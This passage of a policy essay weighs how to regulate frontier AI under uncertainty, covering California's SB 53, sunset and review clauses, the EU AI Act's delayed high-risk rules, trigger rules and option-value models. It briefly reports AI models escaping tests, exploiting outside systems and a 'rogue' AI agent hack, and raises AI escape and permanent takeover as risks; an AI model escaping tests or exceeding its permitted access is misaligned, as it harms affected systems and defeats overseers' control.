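Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaints, which reached the public through the press, fit that prediction. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, so whistleblowers may help less than was hoped in the California report.

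Illinois's audits could fill part of this gap, and so could two laws that California passed in 2026. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. But if auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, they may not find out whether the company's framework was good enough.

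### Costs and the slippery slope

Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that documentation is a burden by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for the largest companies but a weaker one for a small company with no compliance staff. The state laws reduce the problem by reserving their heavier duties for large developers. Companies now face different deadlines in different states, but the common definition of an incident should save them some work.

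Another objection is that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen and can harm companies' interests. They reply that information leads to laws only if policymakers act on it. If a reporting duty eventually leads to a ban, that will be because policymakers found the reports persuasive, and a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information about the products it uses.

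California soon provided a test of this reply. In November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the state published recommendations for much stronger powers, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, whereas SB 53 leaves companies to write their own. It would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, as well as verified procedures for shutting down models. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement.

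The slope is therefore real, at least in the recommendations. Alondra Nelson, one of the four experts who advised on them, had co-written the academics' 2025 article, so the move towards binding limits has involved people from both sides of the earlier debate. The state justified the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. New evidence persuaded policymakers, as Casper and colleagues said it should, but the best-known of those incidents fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, so the law deserves only limited credit for the change.

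### Whether disclosure takes the place of protection

Some critics have the opposite worry, that disclosure lets politicians appear to act without reducing the danger. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 and dropped safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". After the Hugging Face hack, Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

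Casper and colleagues present process rules as a foundation for later decisions, so they don't claim that disclosure is enough. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) similarly call SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last in *Trust but Verify*. They want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Singer was a lead writer of the California report, so this criticism comes from a supporter of the approach.

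SB 53 doesn't seem to have used up the political will for stronger rules, since California proposed them within a year. But if governments already know how to prevent some of the harm, delaying those rules lets that harm continue. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, to which more than a hundred experts contributed, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It adds that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and face consequences if they don't.

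Where that is true, a government doesn't need another year of reports before requiring the known remedy. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar complaint when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)).

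## Provisional rules with sunset clauses, review clauses and triggers

A government that requires a remedy today may choose the wrong one, or one that suits only today's models. Supporters of adaptive regulation accept that risk and would decide now, on whatever evidence exists, but write the law to be easy to correct.

Provisional rules address the claim that early rules are hard to undo. If a mistaken rule expires after four years, or an agency can change it within months, it does less harm, so a legislature needs less evidence before it acts. But this limits the harm only if somebody actually corrects the rule.

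McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes in which the government committed in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch and gathered new facts for the re-examination. Many programmes met only one of these conditions. Some agencies changed or dropped rules without studying their effects. The US highway safety agency published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

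A planned review can also produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. McCray and colleagues point out that once a decision looks permanent, agencies spend their research money on the next one, and outside funders see little reason to study a closed question. Setting a date to reopen the question gives them a reason, and could encourage research on how much an AI rule reduces the risk. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* suggests that agencies could sometimes design a rule so that they can test whether it works. For example, a regulator might require audits from half the companies a year before the rest and compare the two groups.

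### What happens if nobody acts

Five devices make a rule easier to correct. They differ most in what happens when officials and legislators do nothing.

| Device | Who must act | If nobody acts | Mistake it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature, to renew the rule | The rule expires | False alarm |
| Review clause | A named body, to report by a set date | The rule continues unchanged | Either, if legislators use the report |
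| Threshold an agency can update | The agency, to change the number | The old number stays | Either, as technology changes |
| Trigger rule | Whoever decides that the stated evidence has appeared | The measure never starts | Missed harm, without the cost of acting early |
| Regulatory sandbox | The regulator, to approve a trial | The ordinary rules apply | False alarm |

A sunset clause gives a rule an end date. An agency or committee usually evaluates the rule as the date approaches, and the legislature then renews it, amends it or lets it lapse. The rule's supporters therefore have to win one vote to pass it and another to keep it. The effect reverses if the clause applies to an exemption. If a law excused small developers from testing until 2029, regulation would increase when the exemption ended unless the legislature extended it.

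Under a review clause, the law stays in force and a named body must report on it by a set date. Legislators can ignore the report, so whoever wants the law changed has to make the case.

If an agency can update a threshold, the legislature doesn't have to pass a new law whenever the technology changes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the European Commission can change that number. It consults experts from the member states and adopts an amendment. The amendment becomes law unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. If the Commission doesn't update the threshold, it will miss increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient.

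A trigger rule sets out in advance what evidence would bring a measure into force. For instance, if a test shows that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer must add specified safeguards before release.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company and a regulator agree on a plan for testing a product under supervision for a limited time before it goes on the market. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. The regulator finds out whether the ordinary rules suit the product without relaxing them for everyone. Because companies volunteer for sandboxes, the regulator may learn little about careless companies.

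### Whether promised reviews take place

McCray and colleagues assembled 32 US initiatives for revising old rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They drew on a summary of reports that agencies filed after President George H. W. Bush ordered a review in 1992, and asked lawyers and officials for more examples. They excluded over half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or because it had changed nothing substantial. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Only five of the 32 met both conditions for planned adaptation. The search was informal, and some reviews may have left no trace, but a promise to review is weak evidence that a review will follow.

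The best of the five concerns air pollution. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. The agency often ran late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. Yet the reviews changed many standards, tightening some and relaxing others. They also changed which airborne particles the agency measured. Early rules covered all suspended particles, but research showed that small ones did more harm, so the EPA moved to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. Congress had also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews.

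Aviation relies on investigations rather than scheduled reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics said the regulator had resisted the board's recommendations. The board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities concerned have adopted more than 80% of them. A similar body for AI could have investigated the Hugging Face hack whether or not it met SB 53's reporting threshold.

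In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. Where the researchers could trace a programme's origin, somebody outside the agency had imposed it. Regulators said they had little money to re-examine old rules and worried about looking weak if they changed their minds.

Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, similarly find that progress in reviewing existing rules has been slow overall, even though every US president since the 1970s has called for such reviews. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between the goals of the reviews and the institutions that carry them out. Usually an agency reviews a single rule that it wrote itself. In the working paper that preceded the article, Wiener and Bennear argue that this arrangement suits only some goals, notably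 reducing the cost of that rule. An agency that reviews its AI rule this way might learn how to shorten a form but not whether the form prevents any harm.

### Renewal and lapse under sunset clauses

Sunset clauses should do better, since the rule expires if nobody reviews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and by 1981 36 American states had one. Most of these laws set dates on which state agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. When the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results in *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990), about a third of those states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews had taken a great deal of time and money.

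Texas kept its system, under which a commission with its own staff reviews most agencies about every twelve years. Since 1977 the state has abolished about forty agencies and merged roughly fifty more into others, while most agencies survive with changes. Sunset reviews can therefore have consequences when they are funded, though it is unclear from these figures how many of the agencies Texas would have closed anyway. Closing a small licensing board is also easier than ending a rule that protects people from a catastrophe.

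Surveillance law is a harder test of sunset clauses. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set sixteen of its sections to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It then repeatedly renewed the other two, along with a third power from a 2004 law. Critics of sunset clauses expect such routine renewal, and it happened while most of the public did not know how the government was using the powers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of them to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended that bulk collection. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and the powers lapsed.

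The expiry date did little good while the important facts were secret, but it forced Congress to respond once they became public. A sunset clause in an AI law would probably work the same way. Without reports on incidents or compliance, legislators deciding whether to renew the law would have to rely mostly on the claims of interested parties.

Even a published evaluation may not settle whether to keep a provisional rule. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years. The criminologist Christopher Koper evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004 and concluded that its effect on gun violence was probably small at best, and perhaps too small to measure reliably. Weapons and magazines made before the ban had stayed legal, so it had had little chance to work. Congress let it expire. Supporters could argue that the evidence was immature, and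 opponents that the ban had failed. A sunset clause favors the opponents in such a dispute, because the law ends unless legislators renew it.

A rule can also lapse without anyone wanting it to. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing several licensing agencies, including the one for doctors, because politicians were using the renewal bill as leverage in a dispute about other legislation. The governor had to call a special session to keep the agencies open.

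For AI, what happens to a rule when the legislature fails to act may matter more than the quality of the review. Congress has struggled to pass any law on frontier AI, so a federal rule with a sunset clause would have a good chance of expiring regardless of the evidence. With a review clause, the same inaction would leave the rule in place. A legislature worried about both outcomes could provide for a short automatic extension if it fails to vote, so that deadlock would neither end the rule immediately nor make it permanent.

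### Reviews under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no general expiry date and relies on reviews instead. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to check every year whether to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. By August 2028, the Commission must also consider whether to add new areas of high-risk use and whether its AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has enough power. A report on the entire Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after.

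The Commission can act on some of its findings without new legislation. It can add a high-risk use within the eight areas the Act lists if that use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. It can remove a use if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection. New bans and new areas need a vote by the Parliament and the Council. The Commission's power to add and remove uses lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so the Commission can keep updating the list even if neither acts.

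The first annual review was due in August 2025. *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had postponed it to work on rules for general-purpose models, which it considered more urgent. The review came out on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. The law stayed in force in the meantime, and Article 112 sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

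The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is based on consultations with member states, 547 responses from companies, researchers, civil society groups and others, and a review of 3,791 incidents from a database built mainly on media coverage. Almost half the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved a closer look. The Commission found one likely gap in the Act's bans, none of which covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It proposed no other changes, and member states generally thought it too early to make any.

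The evidence had several weaknesses, some of which the European Commission acknowledges. The incident data ended in May 2025, so the newest incidents were a year old at publication. Respondents who skipped the question about the lists were counted as satisfied with them. The high-risk rules had not started to apply, so nobody could say how they were working.

Chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support show that an adaptive law can lead to the same delay as a policy of waiting. A member state and many respondents raised concerns about them. The Commission concluded that most would not fit any of the high-risk uses on the list, and decided to monitor them and collect evidence "in the coming years". If that evidence showed that they needed their own area on the list, the Parliament and the Council would still have to legislate.

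### Whether the 2026 delay was learning or retreat

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk rules. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. It moved from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys, as Cooley explains.

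The official reason was that the EU was not ready. Companies can show that they meet the Act's general requirements by following detailed technical standards, but the bodies writing these standards were late. The substitutes that the Act allows were also late, and many member states had not set up authorities to enforce the rules. The EU concluded that keeping the original date could raise compliance costs so much that the date was no longer justified.

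Several facts support reading this as learning. The regulation says that experience with the parts of the Act already in force can inform the parts still to come, and the burden had proved heavier than expected. The EU also kept most other duties on schedule, with rules for general-purpose models staying in force and most transparency duties beginning in August 2026. Legislators rejected the Commission's proposal to drop a registration duty for companies that judge their own systems not to be high-risk, and added a ban, from December 2026, covering the gap that the annual review had identified. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the result "far from a regulatory pause".

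The review contributed less to the ban than this suggests. In March, two months before the review came out, lawmakers and governments were already pushing for the ban, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. Political pressure therefore exposed the gap at least as quickly as the formal procedure.

Those who see the delay as a retreat can point to its origin in a wider drive to simplify EU law. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* described the Parliament's first draft response as doing little to restrain the Commission's ambitions. Delay can also be a step towards abandoning a rule, as in Colorado, which postponed its law on high-risk AI and later repealed it.

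Some effects of the delay will outlast it. If a company puts a system on the market before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. As with the weapons ban, a large stock of exempt products will make it harder to tell whether the rules work.

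The delay reduces what later reviews can learn, too.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Experience before the August 2029 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | August 2026 | December 2027 | 20 months instead of 36 |
| Built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months instead of 24 |

The review of whether to add new areas, due in August 2028, will be based on eight months of experience with the stand-alone rules instead of 24. The Commission expected regulatory sandboxes to help fill such gaps, but the same regulation gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to set them up.

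The EU learned that the high-risk rules would cost more than it had estimated if they started on time. It did not find that biased hiring tools or faulty credit scores were less likely or less harmful than it had thought, and the recital that justifies the delay contains no estimate of the harm people might suffer in the meantime. The EU also caused much of the problem itself by setting a date and then failing to produce what companies needed to meet it. Given the new ban, "retreat" is too strong a word for the regulation as a whole. It will become the better word for the high-risk rules if the EU reaches December 2027 without standards and postpones them again.

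### Agreeing on a response before agreeing on the risk

The Commission had proposed a trigger instead of a fixed delay. The rules for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were sufficiently available, and no later than 2 December 2027. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates. For stand-alone systems, they took the latest date the proposal allowed. This gave companies certainty, but the rules will no longer start early if the standards and support are ready sooner.

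Trigger rules for dangerous capabilities instead start a safeguard when a risk appears. Holden Karnofsky argued for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help. If the developer could not do this in time, it would delay releasing the model, or even developing it further.

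People can support a rule that takes effect only when models reach a capability threshold, even if they disagree about how likely that is. Suppose the safeguards would cost $20 billion a year once triggered. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance of models reaching the threshold expects an average cost of $400 million a year, and can accept the rule because they think it will almost certainly never apply. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects an average of $12 billion, but can accept the rule because they expect it to apply when the safeguards are needed. Both must still agree that the capability would be dangerous and that the safeguards would be worth their cost. Someone who thinks terrorists could get the same help from a textbook has no reason to accept the rule, however likely they think models are to reach the threshold.

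Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes similar triggers for governments' own use of AI. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework in practice.

Triggers that track danger closely are hard to measure. A threshold based on computing power is relatively easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Whether a model helps a novice build a weapon is much more closely related, but uplift studies can measure this only indirectly. If no test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, the rule will never take effect, and a government may believe it has protection that it lacks. With a vague test, sceptics and people worried about the risk will repeat their original disagreement when the results come in.

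A trigger rule therefore needs to specify who runs the test, how often, and what follows from an unclear result. The developers who added biological safeguards in 2025 treated an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold. Requiring this by law would close the gap left by poor tests, but it would also move the burden of proof to the developer, and sceptics who had agreed to a rule they thought would probably never apply might withdraw their support. The threshold also has to be set some way below the level of capability that is actually dangerous, because a model can become more capable between tests and safeguards take time to build.

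### What it costs to keep a rule open

Companies plan years ahead, and a rule that may change makes planning harder. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that upsets their plans. The AI Act's delay also penalised companies that had prepared for August 2026. They paid for compliance well before they needed to, while rivals that had gambled on a postponement saved the money. Companies may now be slower to prepare for December 2027. A legislature can limit this damage by saying in advance which parts of a rule may change, when, and on what evidence.

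Every renewal or review also gives lobbyists another opportunity. Large developers can afford to make their case each time, whereas McCray and colleagues suspect that public-interest groups fear being outmatched in repeated fights over the same rules. Permanent laws can be reopened too. The AI Act had no general sunset clause, yet the Commission proposed reopening it less than sixteen months after it entered into force. A scheduled review at least lets the weaker side know when to prepare, and an independent assessment of the evidence, like those for US air standards, gives it something to cite.

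Speed is harder to fix. Xavier recommends reviewing the arrangements for public-sector AI every three or six months, which would suit the pace of the technology better than a yearly report. But the Commission missed the deadline for its first annual review while it was preparing other AI rules. More frequent deadlines would lead to more missed ones unless governments paid for the staff to meet them. Reviewing a rule after a serious incident, as aviation investigators do, would let limited staff focus on cases where there is something new to learn, provided somebody has a duty to report the incident.

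## When waiting for information is worth its cost

Reviewing a rule achieves little if no finding could change it, and the same is true of waiting for research before making one. Decision theorists measure the usefulness of such research by its "value of information", which is how much better a decision maker can expect to do by learning the results before choosing. This value is zero if every possible result would lead to the same choice.

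Suppose, using invented numbers, that a danger has a 10% chance of being real. If real, it will cause a loss of 500, and a rule that costs 20 would prevent all of it. The rule is worth its cost if the probability is above 4%, so the government should regulate on what it already knows. Researchers then propose a study with an 80% chance of lowering the probability to 5% and a 20% chance of raising it to 30%. Both figures are above 4%, so the government would regulate whatever the study found and has no reason to wait for it.

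A more precise study might lower the probability to 2% or raise it to 42%, with the same 80% and 20% chances. If the probability fell to 2%, the government would drop the rule and accept an expected loss of 10 instead of the rule's cost of 20. The study is worth 8, because it has an 80% chance of saving 10. If the study's cost plus any harm during the research exceeds 8, the government should regulate without it.

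Anyone who asks for more research before a rule is adopted should be able to name a result that would change the decision. If a senator would oppose a licensing law and a campaigner would support it regardless of what uplift studies found, their disagreement must be about something else, and more studies won't resolve it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting is worth more when one of the choices is permanent. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity that would otherwise look worthwhile. Henry studied a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind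 taking risks.

An example based on the two-period model in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) shows why. Clearing a forest for farming would earn 10 this year. From next year, the cleared land has a 60% chance of being worth 40 and a 40% chance of being worth −50 if the forest turns out to have contained something valuable. A planner who uses only the average of these values, which is 4, expects 14 from clearing now and 4 from clearing next year, so clears it now.

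But if the planner will know by next year what the forest contains, the value of waiting rises from 4 to 24, which is better than 14. The planner would clear the forest only in the good case, which has a 60% chance and is worth 40. The extra 20 is the option value of waiting, and it comes entirely from the 40% chance of avoiding a loss of 50.

A permanent decision can still be right once option value is counted. If clearing the forest earned 30 this year instead of 10, the planner could expect 34 from clearing now and should go ahead. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that a decision maker gains nothing from delay if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD summarises, option value justified some extra conservation, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

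### Permanent harm and permanent rules

Option value favours delaying irreversible steps until people know more. It therefore supports restricting AI if developing it is the irreversible step, but leaving AI alone if passing a law is.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that the two effects "work in opposite directions". A power company that has to install equipment to clean its exhaust can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, so waiting has a benefit. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so acting before they build up also has a benefit. Ignoring the first effect biases an ordinary cost-benefit test towards regulation, and ignoring the second biases it against regulation. As Pindyck reports, the economist Charles Kolstad found that faster learning justifies lower emissions now if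 a policy has no unrecoverable costs. If it does have such costs, uncertainty could justify either higher or lower emissions now.

In Pindyck's model, a pollutant accumulates, the harm per unit changes unpredictably, and the government can make one permanent cut in emissions at a cost it can't recover. Greater uncertainty then justifies a later cut. With a 4% discount rate, and harm that has no trend but varies by about 20% a year, his formula implies that the government should wait until the harm is twice as large as an ordinary cost-benefit test would require. If the harm varies by about 40% a year, the government should wait until it is nearly four times as large as that test would require.

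These results depend on harm being gradual, so they support opponents of early AI rules only if harm from AI is gradual too. In the model, one more year of delay adds only one more year of pollution. If a single release could cause most of the damage, delay would be far more dangerous. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) accepts that an unknown threshold for catastrophe is a reason for earlier and stronger action, though Pindyck doesn't think anyone knows how much earlier or stronger.

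### A model with both kinds of permanence

A simple model can include both permanent harm and permanent rules. Suppose AI poses a serious risk with probability 0.1. If the risk is real and the government does nothing, there is a probability q that a loss of 500 occurs before anyone learns that the risk is real. Restricting AI in the meantime costs 20 and prevents that loss. Once people know whether the risk is real, a government that waited and one that restricted AI face the same choices, so their later costs cancel out.

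Waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 500 × q, or 50q. The government should restrict AI if this is more than 20, that is, if q is above 0.4.

Now suppose that if the risk turns out not to be real, there is a 0.5 probability that the rule stays in place anyway and costs another 100. The chance that the risk isn't real is 0.9, so this adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 100, or 45, to the expected cost of restricting AI, bringing it to 65. Waiting costs at most 50, so restricting AI is always worse than waiting, even if the harm is certain to occur before we learn whether the risk is real.

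If a sunset clause reduces the probability of survival to 0.1, the extra cost falls to 9 and the total to 29.

| Chance that an unneeded rule survives | Expected cost of restricting now | Restrict if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 65 | Never |
| 0.1, with a sunset clause | 29 | 0.58 |

Two legislators could agree on how likely and how serious an AI risk is and still vote differently on whether to regulate it, because one expects a bad rule to be repealed and the other doesn't. Evidence about how often legislatures repeal bad rules would be more useful to them than another study of AI.

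The table may make sunset clauses look better than they are. Their record is mixed, and they can end a rule that people still need. If there were a 20% chance that political deadlock would end the rule even though the risk was real, causing the loss of 500, restricting AI would cost another 10. The government should then restrict AI only if q was above 0.78.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that waits for evidence may no longer be able to act effectively once the evidence is in. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, when it is still easy to change. By the time its harmful effects are clear, he wrote, it has often become so much a part of the economy that change is "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem,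 the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Part of the difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it, and that people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it. A school that has redesigned its courses around chatbots would have trouble giving up the chatbots, even if it found that pupils were learning less.

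In the model, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be too entrenched to control by the time people learn that the risk is real, so the loss of 500 happens anyway. The expected cost of waiting then rises from 50q to 25 + 25q. For any value of q, this makes restricting AI at a cost of 20 better than waiting. With the sunset clause, restricting AI is better when q is above 0.16, instead of 0.58. But if an unneeded rule has a 50% chance of staying in place, restricting AI is still never better, because its cost of 65 is more than waiting can ever cost.

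How entrenched AI becomes depends on the product. A company can, within a day, withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights. The value of waiting also depends on how quickly the government can act. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites earlier work warning that delaying a decision counts as a real option only if the decision maker can credibly act later. A legislature that usually takes years to pass a technology law has a weaker option to act later than a regulator that already has emergency powers.

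Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct later, which applies to technologies as well as laws. The economist Joshua Gans proposes one way to keep AI correctable, which is to fund research into several designs so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant one turns out to be dangerous. He cites nuclear power as a warning. Military needs shaped the early choice of reactor, and the industry stayed with it, although other designs might have been safer or more efficient.

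### Where the information comes from

The model also assumes that the government is certain to learn the truth after one period, at no cost. If learning it takes two periods, with the same chance of harm in each, a temporary restriction costs 40, and the government should restrict AI only if q is above about 0.55. If it takes three periods, the restriction costs 60, more than the entire expected loss of 50. A costly temporary restriction is therefore easiest to justify when an answer is likely soon and the government uses the time to get it.

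That result assumes the rule costs the same every period, while the harm can occur only once. Climate policy is different because much of the cost comes at the start and the damage accumulates. In a climate example, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly. If learning is slow and the climate could pass a tipping point quickly, early action is better.

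Answers to many questions about AI will not arrive just because time passes.

| Question | What could answer it | What happens if a government only waits |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model help novices more than the internet does? | Uplift studies | It learns something if somebody pays for the studies |
| Do pupils learn less when they use chatbots? | Use in many schools | It learns as schools adopt them, but some may be unable to go back |
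| Has a model tried to escape during a developer's own tests? | Disclosure by the developer | It may never find out |
| Could an AI system take control permanently? | Perhaps only the event itself | It gets no decisive answer in time |

If developers already have the answer, requiring them to disclose it can be worth far more than waiting. In the first example, the more precise study was worth 8. A disclosure rule that produced the same information at a cost of 1 would be well worth adopting, even if the government then decided that no further rule was necessary.

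Option value no longer helps a government decide whether to regulate when only a disaster would reveal whether the danger is real, because waiting for the answer means suffering the loss. If the government prevents the disaster, it may never get an answer and would have to keep bearing the burdens of the rule without one. It therefore has to weigh a long-lasting rule against the danger using whatever evidence exists now.

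### How fast to adopt AI while learning about it

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies these ideas to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some of the sectors using it can't switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think one is, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology.

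In the economists' numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have adopted the technology by then cannot stop using it, and the harm in each is between one and five times what the sector produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster, reaching every sector after about 40 years.

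If the technology improves faster, adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years in the example, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm grows with the technology's abilities. Rapid growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay does little damage compared with a permanent mistake. When the harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

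The delay is this long partly because the example assumes that the new technology is initially no more productive than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. Under the model's formula, no sector should adopt the slower-growing version for about 18 years. If that version were 20% more productive than the old technology from the start, the first sectors should adopt it after about three years, though full adoption would still take about 35 years. The example supports a gradual rollout much more strongly than any particular timetable.

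In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because others suffer part of the harm. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but a government would need detailed information to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider letting low-risk sectors use the technology freely and barring it from high-risk sectors until people have learned more. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it differs from the supervised trials under the EU AI Act.

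*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a case in which people can discover AI's harms only by using it. In the model, wider use makes discovery more likely, and people learn nothing by waiting. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", his term for the assumption that researchers can discover harms without wide adoption.

Suppose universal adoption of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but also causes harm of 50 in each if AI turns out to be harmful. If nothing more can be learned about whether AI is harmful, a government should allow it only if the chance that it is harmful is below 20%. The table shows how much adoption the government should allow in the first period under different assumptions. In the last column, a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting a real harm. The figures are calculated from Gans's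 payoffs because two of the solutions printed in the January 2024 version of his paper contain algebraic errors.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, adoption reversible | Learning by use, adoption irreversible | Lab learning, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | All | All | 71% | None |
| 22% | None | All | 44% | None |
| 30% | None | All | None | None |

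When the chance of harm is 22%, using AI for one period has an expected result of −1, because the benefit is 10 and the expected harm is 11. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 78% chance that it is harmless and will bring another 10 in the next period, an expected gain of 7.8. If a government can withdraw AI after bad news, it should accept the expected loss of 1 to find out.

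If AI adoption is irreversible, the government has to weigh what it learns from adoption against the harm it can't undo. A government that expects AI to be beneficial should allow less adoption than it would if it couldn't learn this way, while a slightly pessimistic one should allow some instead of none. If laboratory research could provide the same information, the government should hold back adoption in either case.

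### Why the recommendations differ

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend gradual adoption because information about AI's risks arrives over time and adoption may be permanent. Gans often recommends faster adoption because people learn about the risks by using AI, and his case is strongest when they can reverse their decision. They could reach these different conclusions even if they agreed about how dangerous AI is.

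Environmental economists had the same argument decades earlier. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished "independent learning", which happens without development, from "dependent learning", which requires it. Biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. They wrote that which kind of learning applies is an empirical question. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the case for holding back can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

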